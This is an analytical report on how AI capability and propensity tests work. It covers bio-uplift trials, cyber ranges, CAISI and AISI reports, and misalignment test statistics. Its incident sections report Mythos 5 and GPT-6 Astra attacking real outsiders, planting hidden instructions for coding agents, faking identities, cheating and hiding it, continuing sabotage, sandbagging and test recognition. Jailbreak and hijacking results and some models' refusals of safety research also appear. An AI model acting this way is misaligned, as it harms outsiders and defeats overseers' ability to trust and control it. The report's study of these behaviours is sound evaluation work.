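The best public example of such a comparison comes from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the researchers ran between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

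The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Before the assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, so the two groups started with similar skills.

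The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks began with handling small volumes of liquid and included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave goals but no instructions to the participants, who had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

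The preregistered main measure was whether a person completed all three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, an uplift ratio of 0.79, but the gap amounts to one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

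The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all the tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 85%. They designed this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

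The transcripts help explain why AI wasn't more useful. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for the assembly task. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users came to trust the models less, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

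### What the trial can show about newer models

The trial does not rule out that AI models help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculated that at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The top of the interval for a typical task suggests that mid-2025 models probably did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed on such a task, at least with this amount of training and time. That counts against claims that these models could turn beginners into competent virologists.

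The result from Hong and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Those models are more capable, people have had more practice with them, and developers have connected models to specialist biology software that makes fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their study also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, so the result understates the risk in some ways and overstates it in others.

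Two of the findings should stay relevant longer than the headline number. First, the models did well on biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. This gap may narrow as models improve, but an agency cannot assume that a high benchmark score means high uplift. Second, more than half of the novices in the baseline group, who had only the internet, managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

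Repeating this trial with current models would resolve more than debating its results, but it would be slow. The sessions took eight weeks, and the paper appeared about six months after they ended. In the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, testers could run question sets and automated tasks but not a trial like this one, so any decision before release has to rely on those quicker, less realistic tests.

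### From hacking puzzles to a simulated network

Testers can measure a model's cyberattack abilities more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons, because the model can carry out an entire cyberattack on a computer. They can watch it attack a system instead of judging whether its advice would help someone else do so. Their tests range roughly from isolated knowledge to a complete operation.

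The simplest tests are question sets. They are quick to run and check whether a model can recall a fact or explain a method, but a model can pass them without being able to break into anything. AISI began with chat-based questions in 2023 and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These are easy to mark because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

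In a harder test, the model has to write a single working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in software. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each one, the model receives the flawed software and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for 16 levels of progress, from making the program crash to taking full control. This scoring gives more information about a model's skill than a pass or fail would, but all the flaws have already been found and fixed.

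Real intruders have to combine many such skills, so testers also build attack ranges. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database and take the data. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps fall into nine milestones, so a model that gets halfway earns partial credit. In the runs reused in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model works in a loop of reasoning and acting, has standard security tools, and condenses its earlier work when the record grows too long.

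Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that imitates industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

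With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones. The results on the second range make it more likely that the improvement is real. In its February 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks, NIST warned more generally that common ways of reporting scores can rest on unstated assumptions and fail to measure uncertainty.

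The range is also easier to attack than most real networks. It has no defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It is adding active defences to its tests, partly because the undefended tests are becoming too easy for the best models.

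Cyber tests seldom have a control group like the one in the laboratory trial. Instead, AISI measures the difficulty of a task by how long human experts need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of its narrower tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes of expert work. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models exceeded the trend. But only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the figures for the best models are rough.

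This yardstick measures how much a model can do alone, which is related to uplift but not the same. Someone who could not attack the network at all has a p₀ close to zero. If that person could start the agent as skilfully as AISI's staff did, p₁ would be the model's own success rate, and the uplift difference on this range would be about 60 percentage points for the newer Mythos Preview. For a professional intruder, the difference would be much smaller, and the model would mainly save time.

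### Why nuclear tests need cleared staff

Tests for help with nuclear weapons cannot be public in the same way. American law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it is produced, even by someone who has never worked for the government. The author of a good question has to know which facts separate a workable design from a failure, and the question itself may point to them. The marker also needs the correct answer. A physicist without a clearance could check a model's answer against published books, but the books omit or get wrong some of what matters most.

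Even the grades given to a model's answers can be secret, because an official who tells a developer that a particular answer about weapon design was right has confirmed a secret to someone who may not have a clearance. If the model produces restricted information, the record of the conversation and the computer that holds it also need protection. So the people who write the questions, run the model and grade the answers all need clearances.

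Radiological hazards involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. More of the relevant science is public, because hospitals and industry use such material. Questions about weaknesses in how that material is protected, or about what the government knows of particular threats, still require staff with security clearances.

Researchers also cannot run a controlled trial, because that would mean asking volunteers to design a bomb. Experts therefore have to judge what a person could have learned from open sources and how much the model's answers would add. Unlike a count of successful samples, that judgment depends on the expert, and outsiders cannot check it. The NNSA helped Anthropic build a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions, but it has not published its test questions or the scores of individual models. CAISI's public role does not extend to nuclear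 weapons, which NIST leaves out of its examples of the risks the centre should test for.

### Setting a threshold

Before an agency can use a test score to decide what to do, someone has to decide how much help from a model is too much. Hong and colleagues noted that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. Suppose an agency set its limit at a doubling of success on a typical task. The laboratory trial's interval for such a task includes values on both sides of that limit. The agency would let the model through if it acted only on proof of danger, but not if it demanded proof of safety, and the trial's results can't show which policy is better.

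Cyber thresholds raise a similar problem with repeated attempts. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed AISI's range once in 10 tries. An attacker with the same odds on each of 10 attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed. A threshold has to specify the number of attempts and the token budget as well as the score, or a tester could change whether a model crosses it by changing either one. It is unknown whether the NSA's classified threshold does this.

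### CAISI's published reports

CAISI's public capability reports have mostly covered Chinese open-weight models, which it can download and test after release, with American models included for comparison. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and the commerce secretary took this as proof that American AI "dominates". CAISI also published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on two sets of hacking tasks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, and on a measure of political censorship that it called a "CCP alignment score", after the Chinese Communist Party.

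In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. CAISI committed to nine benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used questions that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have picked the tests that favored its model.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI used Item Response Theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given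 task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

That scale covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning as well as hacking, so it doesn't measure danger. The separate cyber scores come closer.

| Model and date of report | Cyber measure | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Difficult capture-the-flag tasks solved | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
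| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Difficult capture-the-flag tasks solved | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | ExploitBench credit earned | 21% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ExploitBench flaws on which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 (average of the most capable models) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 (average of the most capable models) |

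For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. It sent the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them. But it never refused any of 10 ExploitBench tasks, whose wording showed no malicious purpose. A safeguard offers little protection if it works only when attackers reveal their intent. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, but CAISI measured only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, so a detailed wrong answer would count against the model even though it would be useless to an attacker.

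CAISI's most recent public capability report seems to be its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary report on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers ran only a selection of cyber tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed people, reported in June that officials had told CAISI to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out that month's executive order. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out later, so either the halt had exceptions or someone relaxed it for a time. On 13 August, the day after the Kimi K3 update, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments.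 He also complained that it was withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

### The tester supplies the harmful goal

All these tests assume that a person has already decided to do harm. In the laboratory trial, the researchers set the goals. On the attack range, AISI "explicitly directed" Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. This is a sensible way to study misuse because a real attacker would give similar orders. Without them, a skilled model might not attack, and would then score zero.

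The score also does not reflect the model's own inclinations. Two models that each finish the range in 6 of 10 attempts would get the same score, even if one would never attack anything without an order and the other would break into a neighbouring network whenever that made an ordinary assignment easier. Removing the safeguards makes the models even harder to tell apart, because it deliberately suppresses some of the behaviour that might distinguish them.

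The score can even omit misconduct during the test itself. The step count on a range records how far the agent got towards the database, but not what else it did on the way. When Mythos 5 put pressure on a real maintainer in the July 2026 incident, it was acting outside the exercise, so nothing it did there could have changed its score.

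## How tests for misaligned behaviour work, and which government bodies have run them

In capability tests for cyberattacks, testers tell the model to attack. To learn whether a model would attack without being told to, they give it a legitimate task, leave open a forbidden way to complete it, and see whether the model uses it. They repeat the test many times and report the share of runs in which it did, which is the model's propensity under those conditions.

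### How testers turn an assignment into a rate

Suppose testers ask an agent to repair a program until it passes a set of checks. The agent could do this honestly by fixing the error, or it could rewrite the checks so that they always pass, which the instructions forbid. If the testers run the assignment 200 times and the agent rewrites the checks in 14 runs, the rate of this misbehaviour is 7%.

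The measured rate of misaligned behaviour depends on the test's design. An agent that lacks the skill to take the forbidden route will score zero whatever its inclinations. If the permitted route is easy, the agent has little reason to look for another. If the instructions are vague about what is forbidden, the testers will count misunderstandings as violations.

Testers also need a rule for what to count. In its cyber evaluations, AISI counts "cheating", which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. AISI reported on 21 July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The runs that led to AISI's own incident took place four days later.

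According to AISI, the models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Testers therefore have to examine what the agent did, command by command. Long transcripts take many hours to read, so testers often have another model grade them and then check its judgments by hand.

Testers can learn little about the causes of misaligned behaviour from a single rate, so they change one condition at a time, such as the wording of a rule, the difficulty of the task or the model itself, and compare the rates.

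### What 10 runs in 122 can show

AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July 2026 illustrate how to calculate the rate, although AISI did not design them as a propensity test. Ten of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions on the live internet, so the observed rate was 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%.

Another 122 runs would probably have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates fit the data reasonably well. For rare events, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If x of n runs contain the behaviour, and p̂ = x ÷ n, then:

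- interval = (p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the July runs, this gives a range of about 4.5% to 14%, and the data fit a true rate at either end about equally well.

The formula assumes that every run had the same chance of going wrong and that no run affected another. The July runs break both assumptions. They involved seven models, and the pooled figure describes none of them:

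| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% depends partly on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all seven had received the same number and kept their observed rates, the pooled figure would have been 3.4%. Conditions also varied because AISI used two cyber ranges and some prompts were faulty.

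The runs also affected one another. OpenAI (2026) reported that, in the July runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The token was for GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. At least one of the two actions that AISI attributed to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore could not have happened if AISI had tested that model alone.

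The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned against comparing the two models by their 17 and two actions, which it called "a count, not a rate". AISI had not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. The number of affected runs is a better comparison, since one agent took many of the actions. If the two models had the same propensity and the runs were independent, affected runs would split nine to one or more towards Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. That suggests a real difference, but the calculation depends on assumptions that the July runs break.

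The five models that took no unsanctioned actions in testing might still take them occasionally. If a model misbehaves at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

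For the 44 clean runs combined, the upper limit on the true rate is about 7%. The table's figure is slightly higher because it uses the Wilson method, which gives slightly higher limits here. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 30%. To show that a model does something less than once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 clean runs.

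The n in the rule has to count only runs in which the model had a real opportunity to misbehave. After four other incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and Claude found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that severe cases are rare in Anthropic's records, but it does not support an upper limit of three in 9.2 million on their rate, because many of those transcripts may have given the model nothing to attack.

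Large samples are hard to collect when tasks are long. The worst of the July sequences lasted more than 34 hours, and thousands of runs of that length would take a great deal of computing time and put more strangers at risk. AISI later moved to shorter, simulated runs that begin late in the task.

### Whether the agent meant to attack a real person

A count of forbidden actions can include honest mistakes. In July, while trying to reach a protected file in a simulated network, Mythos 5 attacked two software developers who had no connection with the exercise. It found them through coincidences, such as a repository name that matched a keyword from the simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported that the model wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were part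 of the exercise.

To check whether an agent misbehaved because of a mistaken belief, testers can correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. An agent that attacks a stranger only because it thinks the stranger is fictional should stop once it learns the stranger is real. Reading the transcript can't settle what the agent believed, because its written reasoning may not be what caused its actions.

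AISI ran this experiment and published the results in October. It gave Mythos 5 a compaction summary, a condensed record of an agent's work so far that lets it continue a task when the full record has grown too long. The researchers then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes and attacked anyway.

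The pattern of errors is also evidence that Mythos 5 was not making an honest mistake. It often wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. A model that was merely confused about its surroundings would probably have made both errors. AISI called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue with its chosen approach. Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable Anthropic models.

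The model may have taken the corrections for part of a fictional scenario, because cybersecurity exercises often include invented people whom the instructions present as real. The experiment would then show that the model ignores information it should have acted on, which is still dangerous, but not that it knowingly attacked a stranger. The researchers also started the model partway through its task, with a record of the earlier steps, and an agent may be more likely to finish a plan than to begin one.

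Anthropic's own analysis makes it harder to blame the test conditions alone. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported that Anthropic restarted the July run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models in much the same position did so in 0 to 13%. These results complicate Willison's (2026) earlier comment that it was "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

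The 83% from the replays estimates only how often a model attacks once it has reached that decision point. The overall chance of such an attack is that rate multiplied by the chance that the model reaches that point. If a model reached it in one run out of ten, it would attack in about 8% of all runs.

### The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also developed a simulated test based on the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the test's 100 scenarios, each of which gives a model a cybersecurity challenge. The testers measure whether the model launches a supply-chain attack on people or organisations unrelated to the challenge.

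AISI ran a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). Astra could not reach any real computers or people. The testers used a version of Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in which an auditor model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the replies that Astra would have received from websites, computers and software maintainers.

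Most scenarios opened with a compaction summary of a long, unsuccessful attempt at the challenge. This put Astra at a late, frustrating stage without hours of earlier work, and compaction messages had also played a part in the July incident. The instructions listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. The summaries suggested some next steps but never a supply-chain attack. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of what followed, and ran each scenario five times with a limit of 200 turns.

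GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6.3% of its runs, but Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During these attacks, Astra also created false identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security warnings. Some runs ended because Astra's budget ran out before it could get past a simulated sign-up check, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

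The 29.2% comes from 90 scenarios run five times each. To measure behaviour more broadly, the testers had set aside the 10 scenarios that most often produced misbehaviour in early testing. If the 450 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 25% to 34%, but the true uncertainty is larger because five runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other. The testers had also asked for scenarios that were likely to elicit this behaviour. The figure is therefore much more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios than for estimating how Astra would behave in a customer's office.

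The zero rate for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios, which the testers expected to be indicative. If that set had contained 50 runs, a true rate of about 6%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, would still be plausible under the rule of three.

On the 10 set-aside scenarios, the testers added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra made the most severe kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs without this sentence and in 4 of 49 runs with it. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on a boundary that the original instructions had left implicit, which an operator can easily fix. The remaining four cases are harder to excuse because the added sentence ruled out a supply-chain attack on an outsider.

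In the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgment and proceed. Astra treated that reply as approval in 44% of the runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A model that asks before acting is easier to supervise if someone answers, but unattended agents often run in software that sends automatic replies like this one, in which case asking provides no protection.

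In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the targets were in scope, and it sometimes attacked after deciding that they were not. Its justifications included claims that the attack was harmless by design, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left.

Souly and colleagues also tried scenarios without compaction summaries and saw similar behaviour, such as Astra setting up fake accounts to get free computing power. They had chosen those scenarios because GPT-5.6 Sol often misbehaved in them, so the numbers can't be compared with the main results.

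### Different tests of the same model

Published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from about 3% to 48%, because they come from tests that count different things.

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations, July 2026 | Attempts to cheat | 12.6% | No figure |
| AISI's ranges with live internet, July 2026 | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 2.9% (1 of 35) | No figure |
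| AISI's simulated scenarios, September 2026 | Attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's own scope test, September 2026 | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

The last two rows rank the models in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement included the company's own favourable comparison but left out AISI's findings, which appeared in the system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model. In that card, OpenAI also reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

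Both results can be right. The experiment with the extra sentence suggests that Astra may respect a boundary that its instructions state plainly but exploit one that they leave unstated. A company can also train a model on situations that resemble its own tests, and the improvement may not extend to situations that outside testers invent. That is a reason for outside testing, but it does not mean that AISI's ranking applies generally. A customer who gives an agent clearly bounded office work might learn more from OpenAI's figures, while one who leaves agents to work alone for days on hard security problems should give more weight to AISI's.

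### Sabotage and sandbagging

AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, for example by quietly doing bad work on a study that might expose misaligned models. This matters because developers increasingly rely on their own models for this research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in the role of a coding assistant inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage. However, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. Refusals are a nuisance to a research team, but they are much less dangerous than hidden bad work because the person who gave the task can see them.

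Later in April, AISI published a second study that included Mythos Preview. In some runs, the model had an opportunity to sabotage research in which nothing had yet gone wrong, and AISI found no sabotage. In others, AISI gave the model a record in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research and tested whether it would carry on. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases, and the other Claude models did so in 0 to 4%.

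In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its reasoning did not match its output, so someone who read only the output would have missed what the model was doing. However, the second kind of run tests whether a model will continue sabotage that is already under way, and does not show how a model would come to start it by itself.

Tests that start in the middle have another weakness. The testers wrote the earlier steps, and the model might notice that they aren't its own work. AISI measured this ability in the sabotage study and called it prefill awareness. The same problem could affect the compaction summaries in the Astra test, which is one reason the runs without summaries are a useful check.

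Cyber filters matter less in the sabotage tests than in the July runs. A model can falsify a result or leave an error in a program without writing anything these filters would recognise, so the main safeguard is its own training.

Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability, is a propensity that can spoil capability tests. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting it. The study used an auditing game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the study doesn't measure how often Anthropic's released models, or any others, sandbag. It does mean that a low score on a weapons test can hide an ability that current detection methods might miss.

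### Agent hijacking and the American tests

An agent that reads web pages and emails may encounter instructions planted by an outsider. If it follows those instructions instead of its user's, the outsider has hijacked it. A hijacked agent may do the same damage as a misaligned one, but the harmful aim comes from a person. Hijacking tests therefore measure how well an agent resists manipulation, not what it would do if nobody interfered.

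OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI did this kind of work in July 2025, when it examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws, which they first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, and the whole sequence succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

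The 50% is how often CAISI's attack succeeded, not how inclined ChatGPT Agent is to impersonate its users, and a more skilled attacker might have done better. CAISI also tested hijacking when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that steered them away from the user's task.

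A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection (planted instructions), while AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders more often without any planted instructions. One incident can also involve both kinds of failure. During the July incident, the Mythos 5 agent, acting without authorisation, planted hidden instructions for AI coding agents, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. Any agent that obeyed them would have been hijacked.

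The American testers have published less about misalignment. CAISI's reports on Chinese models mainly cover capability, compliance with harmful requests and hijacking. Public accounts of its agreements, the TRAINS Taskforce, and work by the NSA, the NNSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the Defense Department do not describe measuring what models do without being asked. These bodies may have run such tests without publishing them. The NSA and the laboratories can work on classified computers without announcing it, and CAISI has published few of its own evaluations. As far as the public record goes, AISI is the government body with a documented series of propensity tests.

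### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI showed in April 2026 that an agent can work out where it is even when its operators try to hide this. The institute placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

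This can distort a measured rate. Let s be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. Then:

- measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model recognises the test in 80% of runs and misbehaves in 5% of those, but misbehaves in 30% of the runs it takes for real. The measured rate will be 10%, a third of the rate to expect in real use. If the model instead misbehaves in 30% of the runs where it recognises the test and 5% of the others, the measured rate will be 25%, five times the rate to expect in real use. Testers observe only the measured rate. They can estimate how often the model recognises the test from what it writes about its situation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

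In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

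In the Astra test, suspicion of a simulation may have increased misaligned behaviour rather than reduced it. Manual analysis suggested that Astra raised the possibility of a simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and it sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. That may explain part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, but Souly and colleagues could not tell how much.

They gave several reasons to stay concerned. Astra often attacked when it was unsure whether its targets were real, and in some cases when it had earlier described them as probably real. It sometimes wrote that it should treat the effects as real and then attacked anyway. Some of its evidence that it was in a simulation was false. For example, it claimed that a digital fingerprint was one character too short to be genuine, when the length was correct. Astra may therefore have decided to attack first and used the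 belief as an excuse afterward, as AISI suspected of Mythos 5. Even in a simulation, an attack outside the permitted scope is a failure to follow instructions.

It is difficult to detect when a model believes it is being tested. Astra's reasoning differed enough from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes missed its remarks about simulation when they scanned whole transcripts, so the testers had to assess each message separately. In AISI's earlier sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 could tell test scenarios from real use when asked, even though Opus 4.5 mentioned the subject less often unprompted. The fact that a model doesn't mention being tested is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

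This problem affects capability results less. A model cannot break into a simulated network by guessing that it is a simulation, so a success proves the ability, at least on that network. A model that recognises a test can still underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, so testers treat a capability score as a minimum. They can't treat a propensity result that way, because recognising the test can push the rate of misbehaviour down or up. The model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or misbehave because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

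More realistic tests would help, but they can be less safe. The July runs were realistic because the agents had access to the live internet, but this also meant that they deceived real people. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. Its testers made the Astra simulation more convincing by giving the auditor model tools for calculating details such as digital fingerprints, and more room to go back and correct its errors, though Astra still found some errors. Souly and colleagues describe both the effect of simulation awareness and the realism of simulations as areas of active research.

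## Whether weapons and cyber tests can stand in for tests of misaligned behaviour

Tests of misaligned behaviour take a lot of computing time, and one extra sentence in the instructions can change their results. Capability tests for weapons and cyberattacks are easier to repeat, and government testers already run them. An agency with 30 days and a small staff might reasonably question whether it needs both. If a model cannot break into computers, evade monitoring or copy itself, it cannot do much harm by its own choice, so a low capability score would indicate limited risk from misalignment as well as misuse.

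### The inability argument

Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Its steps are:

1. To do serious harm against its operators' wishes, a model needs certain skills, such as breaking into systems, hiding from monitoring or copying itself to other machines.
2. Testers can measure those skills by ordering the model to use them and pushing it to do its best.
3. The model scores far below the level at which it could do serious harm.
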